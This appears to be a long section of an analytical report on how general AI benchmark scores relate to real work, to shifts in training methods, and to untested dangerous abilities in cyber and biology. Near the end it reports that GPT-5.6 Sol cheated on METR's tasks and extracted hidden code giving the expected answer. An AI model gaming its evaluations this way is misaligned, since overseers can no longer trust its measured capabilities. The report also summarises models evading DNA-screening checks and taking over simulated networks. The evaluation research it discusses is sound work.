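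They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programming. People would spend less time producing work and more time specifying and checking it. This argument identifies work the tests leave out, but it doesn't show that models would fail at it. Newer tests that include some interaction give a little evidence on whether they would. RedlineBench has models negotiate contracts over several turns, and the best score on Mercor's page is 49.5%, well below the best on APEX-Agents. The leader is Grok 4.7, which isn't among the top five on either APEX-Agents or GDPval. There is similar evidence from Hong's test of models on Epoch's own work, in which none met the standard for employees.

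The published scores may also understate what models can do. Brand and Burnham note that the RLI's computer setup ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop, so models had to use weaker substitutes. In APEX-Agents, models had to use 79 special tools, many of which only wrapped ordinary programming libraries that the models probably knew better.

### Working alone and helping a person

People in this debate often confuse the share of tasks a model completes alone with the time it saves someone who uses it. A high completion rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for saving time.

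Suppose that a task takes a person t hours, that instructing the model and checking its work takes c hours, and that the model succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole task. Delegating then takes c + (1 − p)t hours on average, which is less than t only if

p > c/t

If a ten-hour task takes one hour of instructing and checking, a model with a 16% success rate saves 6% of the time, and one with a 41% success rate saves 31%. If instructing and checking take two hours instead, the 16% model makes the work slower. A general score is at most a guide to the success rate. The time needed for checking depends on the person, the task and how hard the model's mistakes are to spot, as with the bathroom picture.

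This simple model leaves out the value of a partly correct answer, but it helps explain a 2025 experiment by METR. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20% of their time. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from that period, could already solve most of SWE-bench Verified in its best scaffold. Developers who know a codebase can fix it quickly, which makes t small, and they have high standards, which makes p smaller than the benchmark suggests.

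In a follow-up, METR concluded that more recent models do speed developers up materially. The speedup is hard to measure because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to make the work much faster. The raw data therefore probably understate the gain. Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of productivity.

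The change from a slowdown to a speed-up is consistent with the rise in general scores over the same period, but it can't show that the scores predicted the change, because tools and users' skills also improved. A proper test would randomly assign many workers to models with different scores and compare the workers' output.

Company-wide evidence is weaker still. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a survey of executives, who estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years. The executives were guessing, and the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

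### Whether the gaps close within a year

Optimists reply that models soon catch up on whatever they fail at, and the score histories largely support this. The best RLI result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.2% in February 2026, 15.8% in July and 41.3% in November. On GDPval, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs* gives 13.7% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared with 74% for the leader in February 2026. APEX-Agents scores rose from 30% in February to 84.2% in November, with Gemini 3.5 Flash reaching 49.6% in between, according to Mercor.

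Part of the rise comes from changes in the tests. Early RLI runs had a one-hour limit and a budget of $30 per project. By July, models had up to 24 hours, $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and a second agent that criticised drafts. The revised APEX-Agents has clearer tasks, which raised scores overall. But in the July RLI runs, which used similar setups, Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, so better models account for much of the improvement.

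Forecasters have underestimated this pace in software. In January 2026 a METR researcher predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and the researcher raised the guess to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

Whether progress on these tests extends to untested work depends on why the scores rose. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged models' performance on over 6,000 tasks based on the O*NET database. Models improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This is evidence for a general ability, but the study only included text-based tasks that language models could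 attempt. Training models on many kinds of office work would also produce the same pattern, and Mercor advertises more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields as "ready to train on today".

A model can also score high on one test and low on another that covers similar work. Gemini 4 Argon scores 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is corporate law. It scores 27.4%, the best score on Mercor's page, on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks graded on finished documents such as memos.

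## Whether the relationship survives changes in how models are trained

A forecaster can use existing models to learn how index scores translate into success at legal work. Applying that relationship to next year's models assumes that a given score will still go with the same chance of success. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in different groups. An English vocabulary test used to measure reasoning violates it if some test takers grew up speaking Polish, because they will score lower than English speakers who reason just as well.

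For AI models, the groups are generations. Until 2024, developers trained language models mainly to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. If that training helped with some kinds of task more than others, relationships learned from older models may not hold for newer ones.

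### What has to stay the same

The Epoch formula gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models, so it assumes that the relationship between index value and benchmark score does not depend on how a model was trained. Epoch AI therefore publishes a single curve per benchmark that converts any index value into an expected score.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 3 and rewards checking one's work, so its difficulty is 2.5 for older models but 2.0 for reasoning models. For a reasoning model with a capability of 2.5, the old curve predicts 50%, but the model would score 82%. A forecaster using the old curve would still rank the reasoning models correctly among themselves, but would underrate all of them relative to older models. A change in slope could be worse. If the slope fell to zero for the new generation, capability scores would no longer predict how those models rank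 on the benchmark.

To test for invariance, a statistician fits the formula once with shared slopes and difficulties and once with separate ones for each group, then checks which version better predicts held-out scores. This test can detect only changes that affect some benchmarks more than others. If reasoning training made every benchmark 0.3 units easier, the scores would be the same as if the models had gained 0.3 units of capability.

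Suitable data are also scarce, because both groups must have taken the same benchmarks, and those benchmarks can't be ones that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. Pairs of models built on the same base offer a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the base model behind DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 and V3 at 133.1. If the extra training only raised general capability, R1's lead on each benchmark should be about the size expected from a 6.6-point gain. A large gain in mathematics and none in factual recall would mean that the training had changed the model's relative strengths.

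### The rise and fall of the general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for changes of this kind. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped the models into four periods. For each period he ran a principal component analysis on scores from four tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming).

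| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the general factor's growth to every developer scaling up the same kind of model, and its later weakening to developers specialising in reasoning, code and tool use.

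The last drop is almost no evidence for this. With four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the four tests were unrelated, because scores from so few models nearly always correlate somewhat by chance. With three models the average is about 73%, so the 79% for the earliest period is also weak evidence.

Krakauer checked his results with a permutation analysis. He shuffled the scores on each test separately 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and kept a component only if it was larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data. That threshold was 61% of the variance in the second period and 64% in the third, and the first component easily exceeded it in both. No second component passed in any of his analyses. He did not apply the check to the last period, because four models on four tests leave no degrees of freedom. He therefore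 calls the evidence for a new dimension of ability in that period only suggestive.

The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more data, but it could still be due to chance. For any one pair of tests, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and one of 0.73 among seven differ by less than one standard error. Averaging over six pairs reduces the uncertainty only a little, since the same few models appear in all of them.

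Range restriction would also produce this pattern without any change in the tests' loadings. Suppose that a general factor accounts for 90% of the variance on each of four tests and the rest is specific to each test. The tests then correlate at 0.90, and the first component explains (1 + 3 × 0.90)/4, or 92.5%. Now keep the loadings and the specific variation as they are, but shrink the spread of general ability:

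| Spread of general ability | Correlation between tests | First component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 92.5% |
| Half | 0.69 | 77% |
| A third | 0.50 | 62.5% |

These percentages are close to the ones Krakauer found. The range of models probably did narrow. On Epoch's index, Llama 2-70B and Claude 3 Opus, both from the second period, are 13 points apart. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B, all from the third, are within about a point of one another.

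Saturated tests have a similar effect. Once most models score around 95% on school arithmetic, the real differences between them are no larger than the noise between runs of a single model, so scores on that test correlate less with scores on others. Krakauer points out that saturation makes a test useless for factor analysis, and two of his four tests, MMLU and GSM8K, were among the first that leading models nearly mastered.

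He relies more on a different result, which he calls the "Great Rotation". When he added GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) to the four tests and entered the models in order of release, adding DeepSeek-V3 rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, far more than any change he saw with four tests. A rotation of that size hardly matters for forecasting, because general scores calculated with the old and new weights would correlate at over 0.99. On the original four tests, the weights barely moved. This is mild evidence for invariance, although the older models stayed in the sample throughout, which would have hidden part of any change.

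Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the remaining correlations between the five tests were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as models trading one ability for another. But if five tests have nearly equal weights on a component, removing it forces the remaining scores to sum to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 regardless of the models. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods, which is a better hint that the pattern is changing. However, each figure comes from seven models, and this was the largest change among ten pairs.

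The general factor did not collapse in larger samples from 2026, either among Zhu's model configurations or on the agent benchmarks that Hardy, Azam and colleagues combined. But the factor could stay strong in each generation while loadings and difficulties change, and neither study compared these with the values for older models.

### Two models with nearly the same score

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the last leading model that Epoch classes as non-reasoning. Ho and colleagues put its capability at 2.09 and that of o1-mini, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.16. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, that difference should give o1-mini a lead of at most five percentage points. OpenAI's own published results for the two models look very different:

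| Test | GPT-4.5 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | about 8% |

If these tests also had a slope of 3, o1-mini's lead in mathematics would correspond to about ten months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, and its deficit in factual recall to nearly two years. The two capability scores would not have helped someone who needed a model to answer factual questions without looking anything up.

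Reasoning training can't be the only cause, because larger models remember more facts, and GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, while o1-mini was designed to be small and cheap. The near-tie in capability is also uncertain. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and o1-mini at 136.6, with ranges that mostly overlap. But no plausible correction to either score could explain both a lead of 33 points on one test and a deficit of more than 50 on another.

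### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. According to Epoch AI, that was a change from about 8 to about 15 points a year on the published index. METR's time horizon had a similar break in October 2024, when its growth increased by 40%.

Capability scores can rise faster without violating invariance. If reasoning training raised general ability more quickly but didn't change the tests' difficulties and slopes, forecasts based on a model's capability score would still work, and only forecasts based on the date would fail. Ho and colleagues report that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

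The evidence for the break has since become stronger. Ho and colleagues' method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and the real data fell just short of the doubling it required. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well they predicted later data. For the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. Extending the slower line to August 2025 gives a score of about 138, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150.

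The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's conditions, with five attempts and no outside tools, differ from those that recent training has focused on, though Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so progress on other tasks may not have accelerated.

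A more basic objection is that the measures changed along with the models. Many of the benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, the abilities that reasoning training targets. Suppose that models gain one unit of reasoning ability a year and nothing in factual recall, and that the index is an average of the two weighted by the number of tests. The index rises by 0.5 a year if half the tests measure reasoning, and by 0.9 if new benchmarks raise that share to 90%, even though the models improve at the same rate in both cases. The actual index doesn't average scores in this way, but it does assume a single ability, so a similar shift in the tests could affect it.

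METR's tasks could produce a break for a related reason. The shortest are single actions that take a person seconds, while most of the others require many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in accuracy per step raises success much more on these longer tasks. Models had mastered most of the short tasks by about 2024, so their scores would have started to climb faster around then even if accuracy per step had kept improving at a constant rate. The two measures would then agree because of a shared flaw in how they were built, and neither would independently confirm the other.

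The speed-up could be an artefact of this kind, but the objection doesn't establish that it is. The result for the mathematics tests is some evidence against the objection, because a shift between subjects can't explain a break within a single subject. But the newer mathematics tests are much harder than the older ones, and may separate strong models more sharply. WeirdML uses the same tasks for every model, so its lack of a break fits the objection, but it fits Epoch's explanation equally well. Testing models from before and after 2024 on the same varied set of tasks, hard enough that no model has mastered it, would help settle the question.

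If the speed-up was real, extrapolations from before 2024 were too low. If it was an artefact, a ten-point gain on the index in 2026 doesn't represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain in 2023, so a relation fitted to the earlier scores won't hold for later ones.

### When to refit a forecast

At the current rate of 14 points a year, and with a slope of 3, leading models go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark in about 19 months. Below 20%, scores vary too little to estimate a curve well, and above 80% there is little left to forecast. Refitting every three or four months would give a forecaster five or six updates in that time. Recent data also made BenchPress more accurate.

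Refitting on a regular schedule will catch gradual drift, but a new training method can make a forecast wrong within a single release, as would have happened with o1-mini's mathematics score in September 2024. Forecasters should also refit whenever a developer announces a substantial change in how it trains models, and treat the old curves as unreliable for those models until several have been tested.

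The overall trend is a poor warning signal. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a doubling of the pace took two to three months to detect, and false alarms were common. The residuals of the first few new models are more informative, but a forecaster has to compare them between kinds of task. Averaging them doesn't help, because the program fits each model's capability to its scores, so large positive and negative residuals can cancel out.

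Suppose a new model scores 10 points above prediction on each of four reasoning tests and 10 points below on each of four knowledge tests. Its average residual is zero, but the gap between the two groups' averages is 20 points. If individual predictions typically miss by 10 points and the misses are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If models from other developers that use the same training method show the same split, the old relationship probably no longer holds.

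The same check works with capability scores. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks on which developers report results and from benchmarks they don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. A forecaster could also calculate separate scores from reasoning tests and knowledge tests. If the gap between them grew with each release, the pattern of strengths would be changing. But this check can detect changes only in abilities that existing benchmarks measure.

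## Inferring untested dangerous abilities from general scores

Benchmark collections contain few tests of the abilities that worry governments most, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers still have to judge those abilities before each release, and a general score is one of the first things they learn about a new model. There are too many models to test each one carefully. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* ranks that model among 240. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, took five months to build one simulated company network. A biology trial described below involved 153 people for eight weeks.

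A developer can run extra tests because a general score is high, or skip tests because it is low. Wrongly skipping a test is the worse mistake because it releases a dangerous ability that nobody knows about, while an unnecessary test only wastes money. If a test costs $1 million and the missed ability would do $1 billion of damage, skipping the test costs less on average only when the chance of the ability is below 0.1%.

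In practice, the two uses are hard to separate. A rule that triggers tests above a certain score also exempts every model below that score, unless all models must pass some minimum set of tests.

### What developers and regulators do now

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis for any model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly (*System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, 2026). The policy's 2025 version was more specific, requiring comprehensive safety tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have them. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* defines this as either a gain on automated tests in risky fields equivalent to four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Because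 the six-month condition didn't depend on any score, it would have triggered safety tests even for a model whose dangerous abilities had grown while its test results stayed flat.

Anthropic also publishes its own version of the Epoch index, which outsiders have used to forecast time horizons. The company uses its version mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Claude Mythos Preview at 158.3. These scores come from 11 evaluations, down from 25 at earlier launches. If the evaluations' errors are independent, the standard error is now about √(25/11), or 1.5, times as large. Scores on the two indices aren't interchangeable. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.8 a score of 160, and comparing that with Anthropic's 158.3 for Mythos Preview would wrongly rank Opus 4.8 higher.

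General ability was also a reason to test Opus 4.8 less. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests, without trials with human participants or sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below its threshold for novel weapons. It ran no dedicated expert tests for chemical weapons. It considered that risk "bounded" by earlier findings on Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall on the automated biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry.

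The system card doesn't cite the index as a reason for any of this. The comparison uses tests that measure dangerous abilities much more directly than a general score does, and Anthropic applies its safeguards against known kinds of weapon to the model anyway. Still, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the model inherits Mythos Preview's risk profile without a new risk report, and that the card's reassurance sometimes "outruns the evidence". The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

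Two months later, Anthropic used similar reasoning to assess the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low risk of this kind. The card also cites the absence of new warning signs in Opus 5's behaviour. The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indices rank the two models in opposite orders, so whether Opus 5 is more capable overall depends on which index is used.

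The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a related provision for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless they show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety work for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

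Under the code, a general score alone can't establish that two models are similar. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the judgement rests on comparable benchmark results and other characteristics, such as the models' architecture. Developers usually have that information only about their own models, so most comparisons will be between closely related models. That makes the inference safer, since BenchPress predicted scores better when the table contained a close peer. But closely related models can differ in one dangerous ability, as the early and launched versions of Mythos Preview did on AISI's hacking tests.

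### The chance of crossing a danger line

Suppose nobody has tested a model for some dangerous ability, and a forecaster uses its general score to predict that it would get 40% on such a test. A score of 60% or more would count as dangerous. If the forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 15 points, that threshold is 20/15, or 1.33, standard errors above the prediction, and the model has about a 9% chance of reaching it.

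But a developer has to worry about many abilities. With ten untested abilities, the same prediction for each and independent errors, the chance that all ten stay below the line is 0.909^10, or 38%, so the chance that at least one crosses it is about 62%. To get that chance below 5%, all ten predictions would have to be about 21% or lower.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the general score is too low, or if a new training method has improved planning in every field, all ten forecasts will be too low. The table assumes that every pair of errors has the same correlation.

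| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one ability crosses | Average number that cross, when any do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 24% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 9% | 10 |

Correlated errors make a surprise less likely, but a surprise that does occur tends to involve more abilities. The expected number of abilities over the line is 0.9 in every row, so the correlation changes only how they cluster. The bottom row may be worse for a safety agency than the top one, because a model that is unexpectedly good at ten dangerous things could be harder to contain than one with a single unexpected skill.

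A standard error of 15 points is probably too small for a new kind of task. BenchPress's 90% ranges were about 27 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 8, but it had other models' scores on each benchmark it predicted. Nobody has such scores for an untested ability, so the difficulty of the task is a guess. With a standard error of 25 points, the chance for one ability rises to 21%, and the chance for at least one of ten independent abilities rises to 91%. Real forecasts also miss by very wide margins more often than a normal distribution implies.

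### Which dangerous abilities follow general ability

Some dangerous abilities should be easier to infer than others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlated models' results on safety benchmarks with a general score, the first principal component of their results on ordinary capability tests. Many of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. The paper's main complaint was that a developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, also rose with general capability. Other measures, such as resistance to users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules, followed the general score much less.

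Those models are now old, but Ai2's later BenchMIRT analysis also separated general reasoning from the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A general score may therefore predict fairly well what a model knows about a dangerous subject, but predict poorly whether it would share that knowledge.

Knowledge is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview covers more practical work. On Anthropic's nine general tests of life-science ability, Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven. That is about what one would expect from a model with a slightly lower general score. But anyone who used that score to predict that Opus 4.8 would do worse on every test would have been wrong about one of the nine, or two counting the tie.

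Two of the tests aimed specifically at biological risk also favoured Opus 4.8. In one, an automatic grader credited Opus 4.8 with evading the safety screening of DNA orders for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview got credit for none. Anthropic thinks the grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview and doesn't rely on this test for its decisions. In the other, the models analysed unpublished RNA data. Opus 4.8 was better at predicting how well sequences across the whole set would work, but worse at designing good new ones, which Anthropic considers the more relevant skill.

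On that design task, Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two older and generally weaker Anthropic models. If Anthropic had tested only Opus 4.8 and assumed that models weaker overall were also weaker at design, it would have underestimated both. The result shows that a generally stronger model's score may not be an upper limit for weaker models, even those from the same company. The gaps were modest and each model had only eight attempts, so this doesn't show that general scores are useless in biology.

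### Hacking

Two OpenAI models from the summer and autumn of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are a harder case. They had almost the same score on the Artificial Analysis index in the figures from Astra's launch, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* also reports "similar performance". In Artificial Analysis results dated 9 September, all scores are lower and Astra leads by six points.

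The models were much further apart at hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to take over without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results from tests including FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
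|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, at launch | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, 9 September | 47 | 53 |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, the network had no deliberate weak path, but the test was still easier than a real attack because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions limit what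 the result implies about real companies, but they probably don't explain why one model always succeeded and another never did.

A better explanation is that the range is all-or-nothing. On the tests that give credit for separate challenges, Sol already had some success and Astra did about two to four times as well. An improvement of that size can take a model from never finishing a long chain of steps to always finishing it. In the Epoch formula, Zero Energy has a very steep slope, which nobody could have known before running the range.

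Irregular's difficulty labels wouldn't have helped much. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones.

A general score might have worked as a trigger for testing. Astra topped Epoch's index, so a rule to test every record-breaking model would have caught it. The same rule applied to Artificial Analysis's launch figures would have missed it, because Astra ranked fourth of the five models listed. OpenAI relied on neither score. It had rated Sol "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical", which covers models that can attack many well-defended systems without human help. Astra did well enough in OpenAI's own early hacking tests that the company could not rule out "Critical".

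A similar question had come up in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate version of the Epoch index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known software weakness. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

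Even an index made only of cyber tests can't show how good a model is at finding weaknesses, which is half of a cyberattack, and a general index is even less likely to. Epoch considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at this. Records of serious software flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after companies got access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the code of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

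Forecasts from direct measurements were wrong as well. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models completed 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that projection too. Regular testing at least revealed these errors within months.

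### A biology trial with 153 novices

In biology, test scores seem to have made AI look more dangerous than it was. The best models beat experts on written questions about laboratory work with viruses. On one such test, experts average 22%, while Anthropic reports 47% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Someone might conclude from these scores that a beginner using one of these models could do an expert's work.

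Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that conclusion with people. They randomly assigned 153 participants with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was performance on three core tasks.

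| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate that forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |
| Actual completion rate | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters were subject experts and people with a strong record in forecasting contests. They overestimated how well people would do both with and without AI, and expected AI to more than double the success rate. Four people completed the core tasks with AI, and five did so without it.

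These numbers are too small to rule out an effect. They are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter, or raising it about 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results point to a modest benefit. With AI, 69% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55% without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a combined analysis not planned in advance, the researchers estimated AI's effect on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

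Hong and colleagues suggest that experts who use a model can see when an answer is wrong and ask a better question, but novices often can't. Models frequently gave participants incorrect information in one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone work with cells teaches more than reading a description. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

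A model's score doesn't measure this danger, which depends on what a person and a model achieve together. The trial also gives little reassurance about later models. It used models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A more skilled team, or one with better software around the model, could get more help from it.

### When testing can rule an ability out

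The strongest argument for general scores is that they can help evaluators notice dangers nobody has listed. A hacking test gives no information about fraud, and an agency can write tests only for threats it has thought of. A sudden jump in the general score is a reason to look more widely, even if the results of every existing danger test are unchanged. Checking for such jumps also takes little extra work, since developers already run most of the benchmarks.

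A low general score, by contrast, can't justify claiming that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. In the calculation above, even a forecast 20 points below the line had a 9% chance of being wrong, and most real forecasts for untested abilities would be less certain. Ruling out an ability requires trying hard to get the model to show it.

Such trials can fail too, as the attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon did. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, and in one task the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. A test can also make a model look weaker than it is, as the DNA-screening grader apparently did with Mythos Preview. A model's failure at a task is good evidence of inability only if testers gave it suitable tools, enough time and several tries, and checked that it was really trying.

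Once an automated test exists, an evaluator also saves very little by skipping it and inferring the result from a general score. AISI's network took five months to build, but a typical successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Trials with people are harder to repeat, because every new model would need another group of novices and another eight weeks in the laboratory. For these trials, a general score can help evaluators decide which models to test first.
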